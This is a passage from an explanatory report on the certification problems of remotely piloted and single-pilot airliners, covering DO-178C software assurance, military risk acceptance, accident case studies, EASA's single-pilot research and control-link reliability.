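| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Level C requires tests that run every statement. Test 1 alone does this because it reaches the instruction that opens the spoilers. Level B also requires the tests to make every decision both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 do together.

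Suppose the programmer typed "slower than" instead of "faster than" when comparing the wheel speed with its threshold. The faulty program would still pass tests 1 and 2. In test 1 the weight on the wheels is enough to open the spoilers, and in test 2 they stay shut because nobody has armed them. Test 3 exposes the mistake because the program would open the spoilers while they are armed for landing and the wheels are still in the air.

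At level A, the testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheel speed. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

Tests come from the requirements, but coverage is measured on the code, so a gap in coverage may mean that the testers missed a case, the requirements are too vague, or the program contains code that no input should reach. Rushby argues that the coverage criterion therefore forces developers to write very detailed requirements, which may matter as much as the testing.

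### Does correct software mean safe software?

All this work shows that a program does what its requirements specify. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, set out the reasoning that DO-178C leaves unstated and found that this reasoning depends on a separate safety process. A program that meets its requirements is safe if they cover everything needed for safety, but a team can follow DO-178C perfectly and still implement a dangerous instruction if the requirements contain one.

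Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard rarely gives a reason for an objective. The committee members who wrote it had agreed on nearly all the objectives but not on why they were needed, or why some applied only at certain levels. The British engineer Andy German used automated analysis tools to compare level A and level B code and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies.

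It is also unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Rushby answers that careful development raises the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The chance of a failure is then at most the chance that the program is imperfect multiplied by the chance that an imperfect program fails. If 1 program in 10,000 is imperfect, and an imperfect one that has survived flight testing fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10 million per hour.

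Rushby considers those numbers plausible for level A, because recent software had been involved in several incidents after far fewer than a billion hours of use. The numbers are a hundred times worse than the limit for a catastrophic condition. Airliners may still meet their target, since most software failures are not catastrophic and other systems can contain them, but the numbers do not support treating level A as a substitute for backups.

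Unlike testing, mathematical proof can show that code matches its requirements for every possible input. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers use proof in place of some tests. Such a proof would not reveal a mistake in the requirements, so Rushby recommends applying the same techniques earlier, to check whether the requirements themselves could lead to a hazard.

### How armed forces approve software

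Military approval gives officials more discretion. In the United States, engineers work from MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of airworthiness criteria. They select the criteria that suit the aircraft and its mission, choose a standard for each, and report how far the design complies.

MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard, rates each hazard's severity and probability and combines them into a high, serious, medium or low risk. Engineers reduce the risk as far as the programme's cost, schedule and performance limits allow, and a named official then accepts what remains. Only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk, while the programme manager can accept a medium one. The command that will use the aircraft must agree to any high or serious risk. A commander may also accept a known risk for an urgent mission.

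Under military rules, a hazard that could destroy an aircraft but is unlikely to occur in any one aircraft's lifetime counts as a serious risk, which a senior official may accept. Civil rules have no similar provision. The FAA can grant an exemption, but the manufacturer has to apply for it publicly and explain why safety would not suffer.

The military approach makes sense for drones because a commander can weigh the loss of one against the value of its mission, and no crew dies if it crashes in a war zone. Airline passengers cannot examine a residual risk, and they have not agreed to let an official accept it for them.

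MIL-STD-882E also grades software by how much control it has over a hazard and how severe that hazard is, and more dangerous software needs more analysis and testing. But each programme decides which analyses and tests to do, so its records may not match the objectives of DO-178C. A military programme can use DO-178C instead. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, points out that the standard's principles are not specific to civil aircraft.

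### Why missing evidence is expensive to rebuild

Much of the DO-178C evidence consists of records made during development, such as reviews, problem reports and the links between requirements and code. A company without these records has to work backwards from the code to write the requirements. Those requirements describe what the program does, including its mistakes, so tests based on them will pass whether or not the behaviour is safe. Engineers therefore have to compare every requirement with what the aircraft needs, often after the people who knew the reasons behind the code have left. The buyer may not have the original documents, as Germany found with its Euro Hawk surveillance drone.

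Reliable figures for this cost are scarce. Rushby notes that the companies do not publish their internal data, and most of the available estimates come from firms that sell tools or advice. The table of objectives gives a rough idea, since moving a program from level D to level A means meeting 45 more objectives and repeating some of the earlier checks with independent reviewers.

Regulators allow some reuse of processes and software. The FAA lets a company keep the processes it used under the previous edition, DO-178B, if they have no known deficiencies and have already produced software for a certified product at the same level or a higher one. Under DO-178C, a developer reusing an existing program can identify which objectives the program has not met for the new use and supply only the missing evidence, working backwards from the code if necessary. For example, a program approved at level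 C needs additional evidence before it can be used at level A.

Service history can also replace some of the missing evidence. The developer has to show that the program did the same job in similar conditions, that its versions were controlled, and that operators reported all hours and errors. A drone's hours circling over a desert are weak evidence for software in an airliner that climbs through busy airspace several times a day.

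A perfect service record would not be enough on its own either, though it can support a claim for level A software. If a drone fleet flew three million hours on one version of its software without a failure, the same statistics as before would show with 95% confidence that the software fails less than once in a million hours. The limit for catastrophic conditions is a thousand times lower.

### Has software built this way ever crashed an airliner?

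*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a common industry claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a failure.

In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. It touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water. The A320's spoilers worked much like those in the example above, so for about nine seconds neither the weight nor the wheel speed allowed them to open. The aeroplane ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The wind and the crew's high landing speed contributed, but the software had met its requirements, as had the software in the two 737 MAX crashes.

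In October 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its sensor units had sent false readings. The flight-control computers were designed to filter out such readings, but their method did not cover false spikes that came at a particular interval. *Single event upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that studies the Sun's effects on Earth, quotes the investigators' conclusion that a "design limitation" in this software contributed to the accident.

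A more recent case is still under investigation. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the US investigators' files, Airbus identified the software design of a flight-control computer as a possible factor. Airbus believed the latest version was vulnerable to cosmic rays, which can flip a single bit in a computer's memory.

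European and American regulators ordered airlines to act within a month, and FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers all A319 and A320 series aeroplanes and 15 models of the A321. The repair was to return the affected aeroplanes to the previous version of the software. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that the new version added a function without enough cross-checking between computers. Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, where the program kept three copies of all critical data so that it could repair a flipped bit.

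The FAA had previously ordered new software for the same A320 computer because blocked sensors could trigger a continuous nose-down command. The agency had also acted after an analysis showed that a later version could let the nose reach an excessive angle in some manoeuvres.

There is no known airliner crash in which the code departed from its requirements, but approved software has helped to cause crashes. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178C therefore seems to be very good at preventing the programming errors it targets.

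The standard may not be the only reason airliner software has been safe. Rushby also points to experienced companies, close supervision by aircraft manufacturers, thorough accident investigation and slow change from one generation of aircraft to the next. A new company building a remotely piloted airliner could adopt DO-178C at once but would need longer to acquire those advantages. It would also have to write new requirements for situations that crews now handle by improvising, and none of the checks in DO-178C would reveal a situation that everyone had overlooked.

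## The pilot as part of the safety case

No list of requirements covers everything that can happen on a flight, so airliner certification relies on the pilots to handle the rest. This reliance appears in the crew rules, in the wording of many design requirements, and in the estimates of how serious each failure would be. A manufacturer that removes a pilot has to find another way to fill that role in each.

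### Why airliners have two pilots

Section 25.1523 of Part 25 requires a minimum crew large enough for safe operation, but it gives no number. The manufacturer proposes a crew size, and the regulator judges each person's workload in flying the aeroplane, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. In principle, a large aeroplane could meet this requirement with one pilot.

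Airline rules prevent this. In the United States, Part 121 requires at least two pilots. The European operating rules require two on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

Some small jets, such as the HondaJet, have design approval for one pilot as long as certain equipment, including the autopilot, is working. But Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, reject simply extending that practice to airliners. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aeroplanes, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

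Cockpit crews have shrunk before. Many early jets had a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and American pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots were enough. By then, jets such as the DC-9 had been flying with two pilots for years, so the task force could look at their record. No comparable record exists for a large airliner with one pilot.

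### Design rules that mention a pilot

Part 25 requires that an aeroplane be controllable without exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength. It also covers the instruments that pilots must be able to see. Even section 25.1309, the rule on system failures, requires warnings that let the crew take corrective action. Some of these requirements make no sense for an empty cockpit if read literally.

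AC377, the aviation autonomy group at the standards body ASTM International, has proposed a way to apply rules written for an onboard pilot to aircraft without one. Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) examined the US rules for small aeroplanes in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*. They argue that each rule addresses a hazard, which usually remains when the pilot moves to the ground. They say an applicant should therefore identify the rule's safety intent, meaning the outcome it is meant to secure, and propose another means of compliance that achieves it.

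How well this works depends on the rule. About 22% of the requirements that mention or imply a pilot concern aerodynamics. One of them requires enough climb performance to clear obstacles, which an automated test flight can show as well as a test pilot can. Others refer to a pilot of average skill. Cook and colleagues read these as "truth in advertising", meaning that anyone qualified to operate the aircraft must be able to get the performance stated in its manual. The applicant could show this with many simulated flights, backed by real ones, instead of a test pilot's opinion.

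The largest group, about 41%, concerns information and controls. These requirements are meant to ensure that whoever is responsible for a task can see what they need and act on it, wherever they sit. If a system does the whole task, nobody has a duty to perform and the requirement no longer applies to the aircraft. That is logical, but it lets an applicant avoid crew requirements by automating more, and the safety case then depends on the automation.

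About 9% of the requirements concern emergencies on board. Nobody can use a hand-held fire extinguisher on an aircraft with no one on board, so the applicant would install automatic fire detection and suppression. It is an open question whether passengers on a remotely piloted aircraft should have an extinguisher within reach.

Cook and colleagues conclude that many uncrewed aircraft could comply without new rules, although some would need special conditions. Most of the team work for companies developing such aircraft, including Northrop Grumman, Wisk, Reliable Robotics and Joby. But they acknowledge a serious gap. An applicant must list every function the aircraft has to perform, and no industry guideline explains how to check that the list is complete across all the combinations of weather, traffic and failures the aircraft may meet.

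The method would also be harder to apply to an airliner. The FAA rewrote the small-aeroplane rules in 2017 around broad outcomes, but Part 25 still contains many detailed requirements about the cockpit and its crew. An airliner manufacturer would need more special conditions, exemptions or findings of equivalent safety. Because the proposal does not cover operating rules, airlines would still need two pilots.

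### How a pilot's reaction makes a failure less severe

When engineers assign a failure to one of the five severity classes, they consider what the crew would do about it. For example, a fault that makes the autopilot lower the nose slowly may be only minor if the pilots will notice, disconnect the autopilot and level off, but it is catastrophic if nobody is there to intervene.

For a small aeroplane, Cook and colleagues calculate that this change would cut the permitted frequency from once in 1,000 hours to once in 10 million. Under the airliner limits, it would fall to once in a billion hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures would also apply.

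Cook and colleagues use the example to argue against simply making every target ten times stricter for uncrewed aircraft. A blanket increase would tighten targets needlessly for failures that pilots never dealt with, and too little for those where the pilot was the main protection. Their reasoning is sound if engineers can find every place where the original analysis relied on a pilot. Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a failure contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

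The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure, so Boeing's analysis did not require a second sensor.

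In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots also faced a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after they had corrected it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement in a simulator without the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. According to a congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and called the outcome catastrophic. A design that depended on one sensor would have been illegal under that classification.

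The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aeroplane with the same fault. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they switched off the tailplane motor and landed safely. Whether pilots can handle a failure therefore depends on who is there and what else is going wrong, but the hazard assessment had relied on them responding correctly. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots.

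The designers of an uncrewed MAX could not have relied on pilots to handle the failure, so they would have had to class it as catastrophic. That is an advantage of designing without a pilot. But MCAS was itself an automatic system that acted on bad data, and an uncrewed aircraft would have many more systems that could do the same.

### EASA's study of flying with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider two ways of reducing airline crews. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), the aircraft would carry only one pilot. A research team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre compared both with current practice and published its results in 2025. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results for one-pilot cruise.

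European airlines already allow a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new concept would leave the other pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes. To assess it, the team reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

#### Waking up to an emergency

The first experiment tested sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor judgement that follow waking and can last up to 35 minutes. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes five two-pilot crews flying an A320 simulator in the early morning after a short night. Electrodes recorded the resting pilot's sleep, and both pilots rated their fatigue, workload and boredom.

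Two crews completed a two-and-a-half-hour segment, in which the resting pilots slept for 99 minutes on average. For the other three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. All five crews faced the same fire, but the pilots in the first two crews had been back together for some time when it started.

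The newly woken crews pressed the fire button and discharged the extinguishers about as fast as the others. They took an average of 6.1 minutes to clear the warning, compared with 2.3 minutes for the others. This step is not urgent, and one slow crew accounts for much of the gap. One of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

The pilot who stayed awake may be the bigger concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue during the segment, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The researchers had not allowed them coffee or food, which would normally help with fatigue. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of a long, early shift.

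#### Deciding alone

In the second experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The resting pilot was always the captain, who left the simulator for a briefing room or a coffee bar and did not sleep. The procedure required a returning captain to wait 15 minutes before touching anything or joining a decision. The team recorded the flights and asked the pilots to rate their workload and situational awareness.

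In one scenario, a passenger's illness worsened while bad weather closed Lisbon, the nearest convenient airport. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the Atlantic. Most of the lone pilots coped with the workload. All of them worked through the first steps for the hydraulic failures by themselves, using checklists on the aircraft's displays.

The first officers' decisions were less reliable. In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice. One first officer had headed for Lisbon after missing the notice that it was closed, and found the mistake only when briefing the captain. Five of the nine captains in the medical scenario started work before their 15-minute wait was over. Pilots called the wait artificial, especially for the captain, who is legally responsible for the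 flight.

#### When a pilot collapses

In the team's survey, 4,161 of about 6,300 respondents provided information on incapacitation or impairment. They reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes severe tiredness, because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation. It also depends on the memories of those who chose to reply.

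Rutten and colleagues cite FAA figures for the 1980s, when 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled US airline flights and the other pilot landed safely each time. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The team found no instrument that detects all forms of incapacitation as well as a second pilot does. A camera can detect closing eyes but may work poorly if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but that would often be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Simons and Maher (2025) add that today's long-haul flights with extra pilots are a poor guide to these risks because they do not reproduce the monotony of flying alone or the sleep patterns of the new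 concept.

Pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask.

#### What the conclusion covers

Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as entering the altitude assigned by air traffic control, but not every decision. For this reason, and because of sleep inertia and incapacitation, they concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for one-pilot cruise. The companion report also listed several unsolved problems with single-pilot flight.

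Fourteen crews are too few to estimate how often anything would go wrong, and the researchers presented the A350 results only as a guide to possible problems. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as members of the project's consultation group. However, manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they intend to install, so the study could not test the equipment on which the concept depends.

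The conclusion is strong evidence against flying today's airliners this way, and much weaker evidence about a cockpit designed for one pilot. The distinction changes little in practice for now, because whoever wants the change must prove equivalent safety. According to Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, EASA's longer-term plan is a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and reduces their workload. It would first have to prove its value on flights with two pilots.

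### Do pilots cause more accidents than they prevent?

Developers of automated aircraft often point out that human error contributes to most accidents, usually estimated at 70% to 80%. Pilots' associations reply that accident statistics include the errors but leave out the flights that pilots save. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for ICAO's 2025 Assembly, the international federations of pilots, transport workers and controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) argue that two people sitting side by side catch each other's mistakes and adapt to events that no designer foresaw. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since manufacturers want to sell a cheaper way to fly and the unions want to protect jobs.

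A working group of the FAA and the US aviation industry reported in 2013 that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one in five normal flights. If there are two accidents per million flights and pilot error contributes to three quarters of them, then over a million flights pilot error contributes to 1.5 accidents, while crews handle malfunctions on about 200,000 flights.

Most of those 200,000 malfunctions were trivial, so pilots did not prevent an accident each time. But if more than about 1 in 130,000 would have ended in an accident without a pilot, pilots prevent more accidents than their errors help to cause. On today's airliners, the proportion is probably much higher than that. Nobody has the data to settle the relevant comparison for a new design, which is harder because automation would handle many of the malfunctions, avoid some human errors and introduce errors of its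 own.

Individual cases can at least show what each side's argument leaves out.

#### Qantas 32

In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore. All 469 people aboard survived. Debris cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the resulting messages. They chose not to follow some instructions to move fuel between tanks, because they doubted that the damaged system could do it safely. A pilot walked into the cabin to look at the wing. When the landing software returned no result, the crew changed the inputs and found that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare.

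The flight supports the associations' argument about unforeseen events. But there were five pilots in the cockpit, two of them to carry out checks, so the flight is weak evidence of what one or two would have achieved. The automation also helped by keeping the damaged aeroplane controllable.

#### Germanwings 9525

In March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Better training or displays would not have helped, because the co-pilot was the hazard. The case shows that a human in control is not always a safeguard, which the associations tend to overlook in their argument.

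It is also an argument against one-pilot cruise. The co-pilot could act because nobody else was in the cockpit, and one-pilot cruise would leave a pilot alone for hours on every long flight. A pilot on the ground would have colleagues within reach, but a malicious person at a control station might gain access to more than one aircraft.

#### Emergency autoland

Some small aeroplanes can already land themselves if the pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can be activated by a passenger pressing a button or can activate itself. It selects an airport based on weather, runway length and fuel, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands and stops the engine. In December 2025 a King Air whose cabin had lost pressure landed near Denver under the system's control. The two pilots aboard had put on oxygen masks and decided to let the system continue.

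This is good evidence that a machine can get a working aeroplane to a runway by itself, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the pilots, because an emergency system is rarely needed. If a lone pilot collapsed once in a million hours and the system succeeded 99 times in 100, both would fail once in 100 million hours. That is still ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition on an airliner. If the same system had to land every flight with no pilot to help, it would crash one flight in 100.

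#### Novices with better automation

A small FAA-funded experiment supports the developers more directly. In *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026), three licensed pilots and three people with no flying experience operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft that could take off vertically. The pilots used displays and controls similar to those of current aircraft. The novices only steered the flight path, while the system dealt with failures automatically. The novices flew more safely and precisely than the pilots on the same route with the same failures.

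The result suggests that good automation can matter more than a pilot's licence when designers know the failures in advance. But the experiment had only six participants and did not test a failure that the automation could not handle.

### What a remote pilot can take over

A remote pilot can do much of what an onboard crew does in the cruise, and has some advantages. A pilot who becomes tired or sick can hand over to a colleague in the next room. Smoke or a loss of cabin pressure on the aircraft does not affect the remote pilot. Qantas 32 happened to have five pilots in the cockpit during its emergency, and a well-staffed control centre could bring together five pilots and an engineer for a similar one.

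The limits come from what the aircraft can report and what it lets a distant person operate.

| Crew task | What a remote pilot can do | What must fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Change height, route or destination | Nearly everything, while the link works | Instructions stored on board |
| Work through a checklist | Any step that the aircraft accepts by remote command | Remote control of switches and circuit breakers |
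| Cross-check another pilot | Check entries and discuss decisions, but miss some gestures and signs of illness | Shared displays, voice and video |
| Notice smoke, vibration or damage | Only what sensors and cameras pick up | More detectors and cameras |
| Recover from a sudden upset near the ground | Little, because the link adds delay | Automatic recovery |
| Fight a fire or restrain a passenger | Nothing directly | Automatic extinguishers and cabin crew |

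In a failure analysis, a remote pilot counts as protection only if the failure leaves enough time to respond and does not also break the link. A single electrical fault could disable both the flight controls and the radio, which is a common-cause failure. Link outages can be a problem even when they are independent of the fault. If a fault that would be fatal if uncorrected occurred once in 100,000 hours, and a remote pilot could always correct it when the link was working, but the link was unavailable 1% of the time, the fault would go uncorrected once in 10 million hours. That is 100 times the limit of once in a billion hours.

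The same difficulty arises if a ground pilot backs up a single pilot on board. Rutten and colleagues think that one ground pilot for each flight would save no money over a normal crew. One person watching several flights could save money, but might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded. If the pilot on board collapsed while the link was down, the aircraft would have to choose an airport and land by itself.

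The researchers therefore expect that even an airliner with one pilot would have to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mainly contribute by making decisions when something unforeseen happened. A remote pilot could make the same decisions, but only with the information that the damaged aircraft could still send.

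## The control link and what happens when it is lost

A remote pilot monitors and controls the aircraft entirely through the control link. In an airliner, the equivalent signals travel along wires that the manufacturer designs, duplicates and tests with the rest of the aeroplane. A large drone's signals may travel through a ground station, a leased cable, a dish and a satellite whose owner mainly serves television and internet customers.

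### What makes a link good enough

Engineers judge a link by its delay, availability, continuity and integrity. Delay is the time a message takes to arrive. Availability is the share of the planned time in which the link works. Continuity is the chance that the link will work through a whole operation without an unplanned break. ICAO had defined these three in much the same way for aviation data networks by 2002. Integrity is the assurance that the receiver will notice if a message has been altered on the way.

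A control link can be highly available and still be dangerous. A link that is available 99.98% of the time is down for 72 seconds in every 100 hours. Those 72 seconds might be 720 dropouts of a tenth of a second, which no pilot would notice, or a single outage that cuts the pilot off from the aircraft for more than a minute. RTCA (2026) plans a new edition of its main link standard for December 2027, partly because reviewers raised concerns about how the current one defines availability and continuity.

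The 99.98% figure comes from a test in which the avionics maker uAvionix fitted three kinds of radio and a controller that kept choosing the best of them. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* gives availabilities of 90.19% for a direct radio link to the ground, 97.37% for a mobile-phone network, 98.51% for a satellite, and 99.98% for the three combined. If the three had failed independently, all of them would have been down together about 0.004% of the time, but the measured figure was 0.02%, about five times as much. This is probably the common-cause problem again, since a hill that blocks one signal may well block another, though switching between radios may account for some of the difference.

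### Half a second behind the aircraft

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 kilometres. A command relayed through it takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft, and about 0.28 seconds near the edge of the satellite's view. The aircraft's reply takes just as long, so the pilot sees the result about half a second after sending the command. Encryption, routing and video compression add further delay and can bring the total to more than a second.

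In half a second, an airliner on final approach at 140 knots moves 36 metres forward and sinks nearly two metres. That hardly matters at 1,000 feet, but pilots usually start raising the nose for touchdown at about 10 metres, where two metres is a fifth of the remaining height.

The delay does the most harm when a pilot flies by hand, because each small correction depends on seeing the effect of the last. Suppose gusts rock the wings from side to side in a two-second cycle. With half a second of link delay and half a second for the pilot to react, each correction arrives half a cycle late. By then the wings have rolled the other way, so the correction makes the rocking worse.

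Link delay is not a problem for an instruction to climb, because the on-board computer makes the quick corrections and the climb can start half a second late. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, a European standard for remote pilot stations is based on the assumption that pilots do not need a stick and throttle and can carry out all instrument flight in controlled airspace through high-level commands. Delay is also a good reason to control an MQ-9 by direct radio during launch and switch to a satellite only for the cruise.

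Satellites a few hundred kilometres up cut the signal's travel time to around a hundredth of a second. But each one passes out of view within minutes, so the link has to switch from one satellite to the next throughout the flight, and each switch could interrupt it.

### When the link drops

ICAO's Council adopted the first international rules on control links in 2021, as Volume VI of Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. ICAO's *Introduction to the First Version of Annex 10, Volume VI* (2023) reproduces the text. Together with the operating rules, it makes a lost link unfold roughly like this:

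1. Monitors in the aircraft and the ground station detect that the signal has stopped or become too poor, and alert the pilot. They must also raise an alert if they fail themselves.
2. A timer starts, and the aircraft normally carries on with its last instructions. The pilot tries another radio path or another ground station. If the link recovers before the time runs out, the event counts only as an interruption.
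3. When the time runs out, the system declares a lost link. The pilot can also declare one if the link is too poor to manage the flight safely.
4. The aircraft follows a stored route. It sets its transponder, the radio that answers air traffic radar, to code 7400, so that controllers can see what has happened.
5. The pilot tells air traffic control as soon as practicable, by telephone if necessary, because the pilot's voice radio may have been running through the same link.
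6. If the link returns, the pilot has to take a deliberate step to resume control. Otherwise the aircraft lands by itself or ends the flight in some other way.

The timer keeps brief dropouts from setting off this sequence. Its length depends on the airspace. In ICAO's *Annex 10 Volume V and VI on RPAS C2 Link* (2020), the drone panel argues that pilots need an objective limit on acceptable interruptions, since a lost link is an important event for everyone nearby. The operator loads the stored route before take-off, and the pilot can update it while the link works. Controllers also have to know the procedure, because it is much easier to keep other aircraft clear when they can predict what the drone will do.

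Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, describes draft rules that would add "LOST C2 LINK" to the radio phrases used during an interception. The drafts also include a warning to fighter pilots that the drone's automatic collision avoidance stays on and may steer it away from their aircraft.

The stored route helps only if the aircraft starts to follow it. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter on a test flight from Maryland, lost its link, and a software fault stopped it from turning back toward its base. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

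Some drones also carry a flight termination system, with which the operator can deliberately end the flight, for example by stopping the engine over the sea. Fiji has put ICAO's operating rules into national law, and under the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), remote pilots choosing an emergency landing place are to put the safety of people on the ground ahead of saving the aircraft. That priority is right for a cargo drone, but with passengers aboard, termination is unacceptable and the flight has to end in a landing.

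### The one-in-a-million sum

Suppose a control link fails for longer than the timer allows once in 1,000 flight hours. If the aircraft could not land without its pilot, it would crash at that rate, a million times more often than the airliner limit permits. The on-board automation has to make up the difference:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

So the automation may fail in no more than one in a million link losses. A more reliable link relaxes this limit only in proportion. If the link failed once in 100,000 hours, the automation could still fail in no more than one in 10,000 link losses. An automatic landing system that worked 99 times in 100 would need a link that failed no more than once in 10 million hours.

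Even a very reliable link does not exempt the manufacturer from designing for its loss, because the ban on catastrophic single failures applies whatever the probabilities. Having several links helps only if nothing can disable them all together. An outage can also affect many aircraft at once. In October 2024 the communications satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in orbit, cutting off customers across Europe, Africa and parts of Asia. An airline that relied on that satellite alone would have lost the link to its whole fleet in the region within the same minute, and controllers would have had to handle all the affected aircraft at once.

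Trials alone could not prove the one-in-a-million figure, because they would take three billion flight hours, as they would for any other catastrophic condition. The manufacturer would instead have to build the automation like an airliner's other critical systems. Using the same automation on every flight would also make sense. If the aircraft always lands itself while the pilot supervises, faults show up at the next landing, and losing the link changes very little.

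A remotely piloted airliner can therefore meet the target only if it can finish the flight without its remote pilot. The pilot would still be useful in situations that nobody had programmed for, so link quality would still matter then. In the uAvionix test the link was down only 0.02% of the time, but even with a link that good, a situation that came up once in 100,000 hours would coincide with an outage at twice the permitted rate.

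### The ground station and the link provider

In April 2006 a Predator B drone that US Customs and Border Protection was flying near the Mexican border crashed outside Nogales, Arizona, close to a house. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot switched to a second console, where a lever was set to cut off the engine's fuel. The engine stopped, although nothing on the aircraft had broken. The aircraft then descended too low for its ground radio link, and without power it could not climb to its lost-link route. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not used the checklist for changing consoles.

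A certificate for the aircraft alone would not have covered the frozen console or the lever. The *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that allocates radio frequencies, reprints the relevant ICAO standards. The manufacturer must test a remotely piloted aeroplane with every type of station it approves, using the specified links and providers. The design must also include a means of continued safe flight and landing after the link is lost. The operating rules allow a handover only to a station type listed on the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and they require the receiving station's settings to match the aircraft's, a requirement aimed at accidents like Nogales.

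Link providers are harder to regulate, since a satellite company does not build aircraft parts. ICAO's rules apply to them mainly through the service agreement with the operator, which must specify the coverage area, performance, security and plans for outages. An operator that runs its own link still needs such an agreement. Before starting service, the provider must show the responsible authority that it complies. It must then warn of planned outages, monitor interference in real time, and never deliberately cut a link without the remote pilot's consent, presumably even if the operator has not paid. The operator must keep checking the service against the agreement and report shortfalls to its own government.

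This makes a provider accountable but does not make the link more reliable. An airline can claim damages after an outage, but the aircraft must still remain safe during it, so the safety case cannot rest on the provider's promise.

### Unfinished standards and protected frequencies

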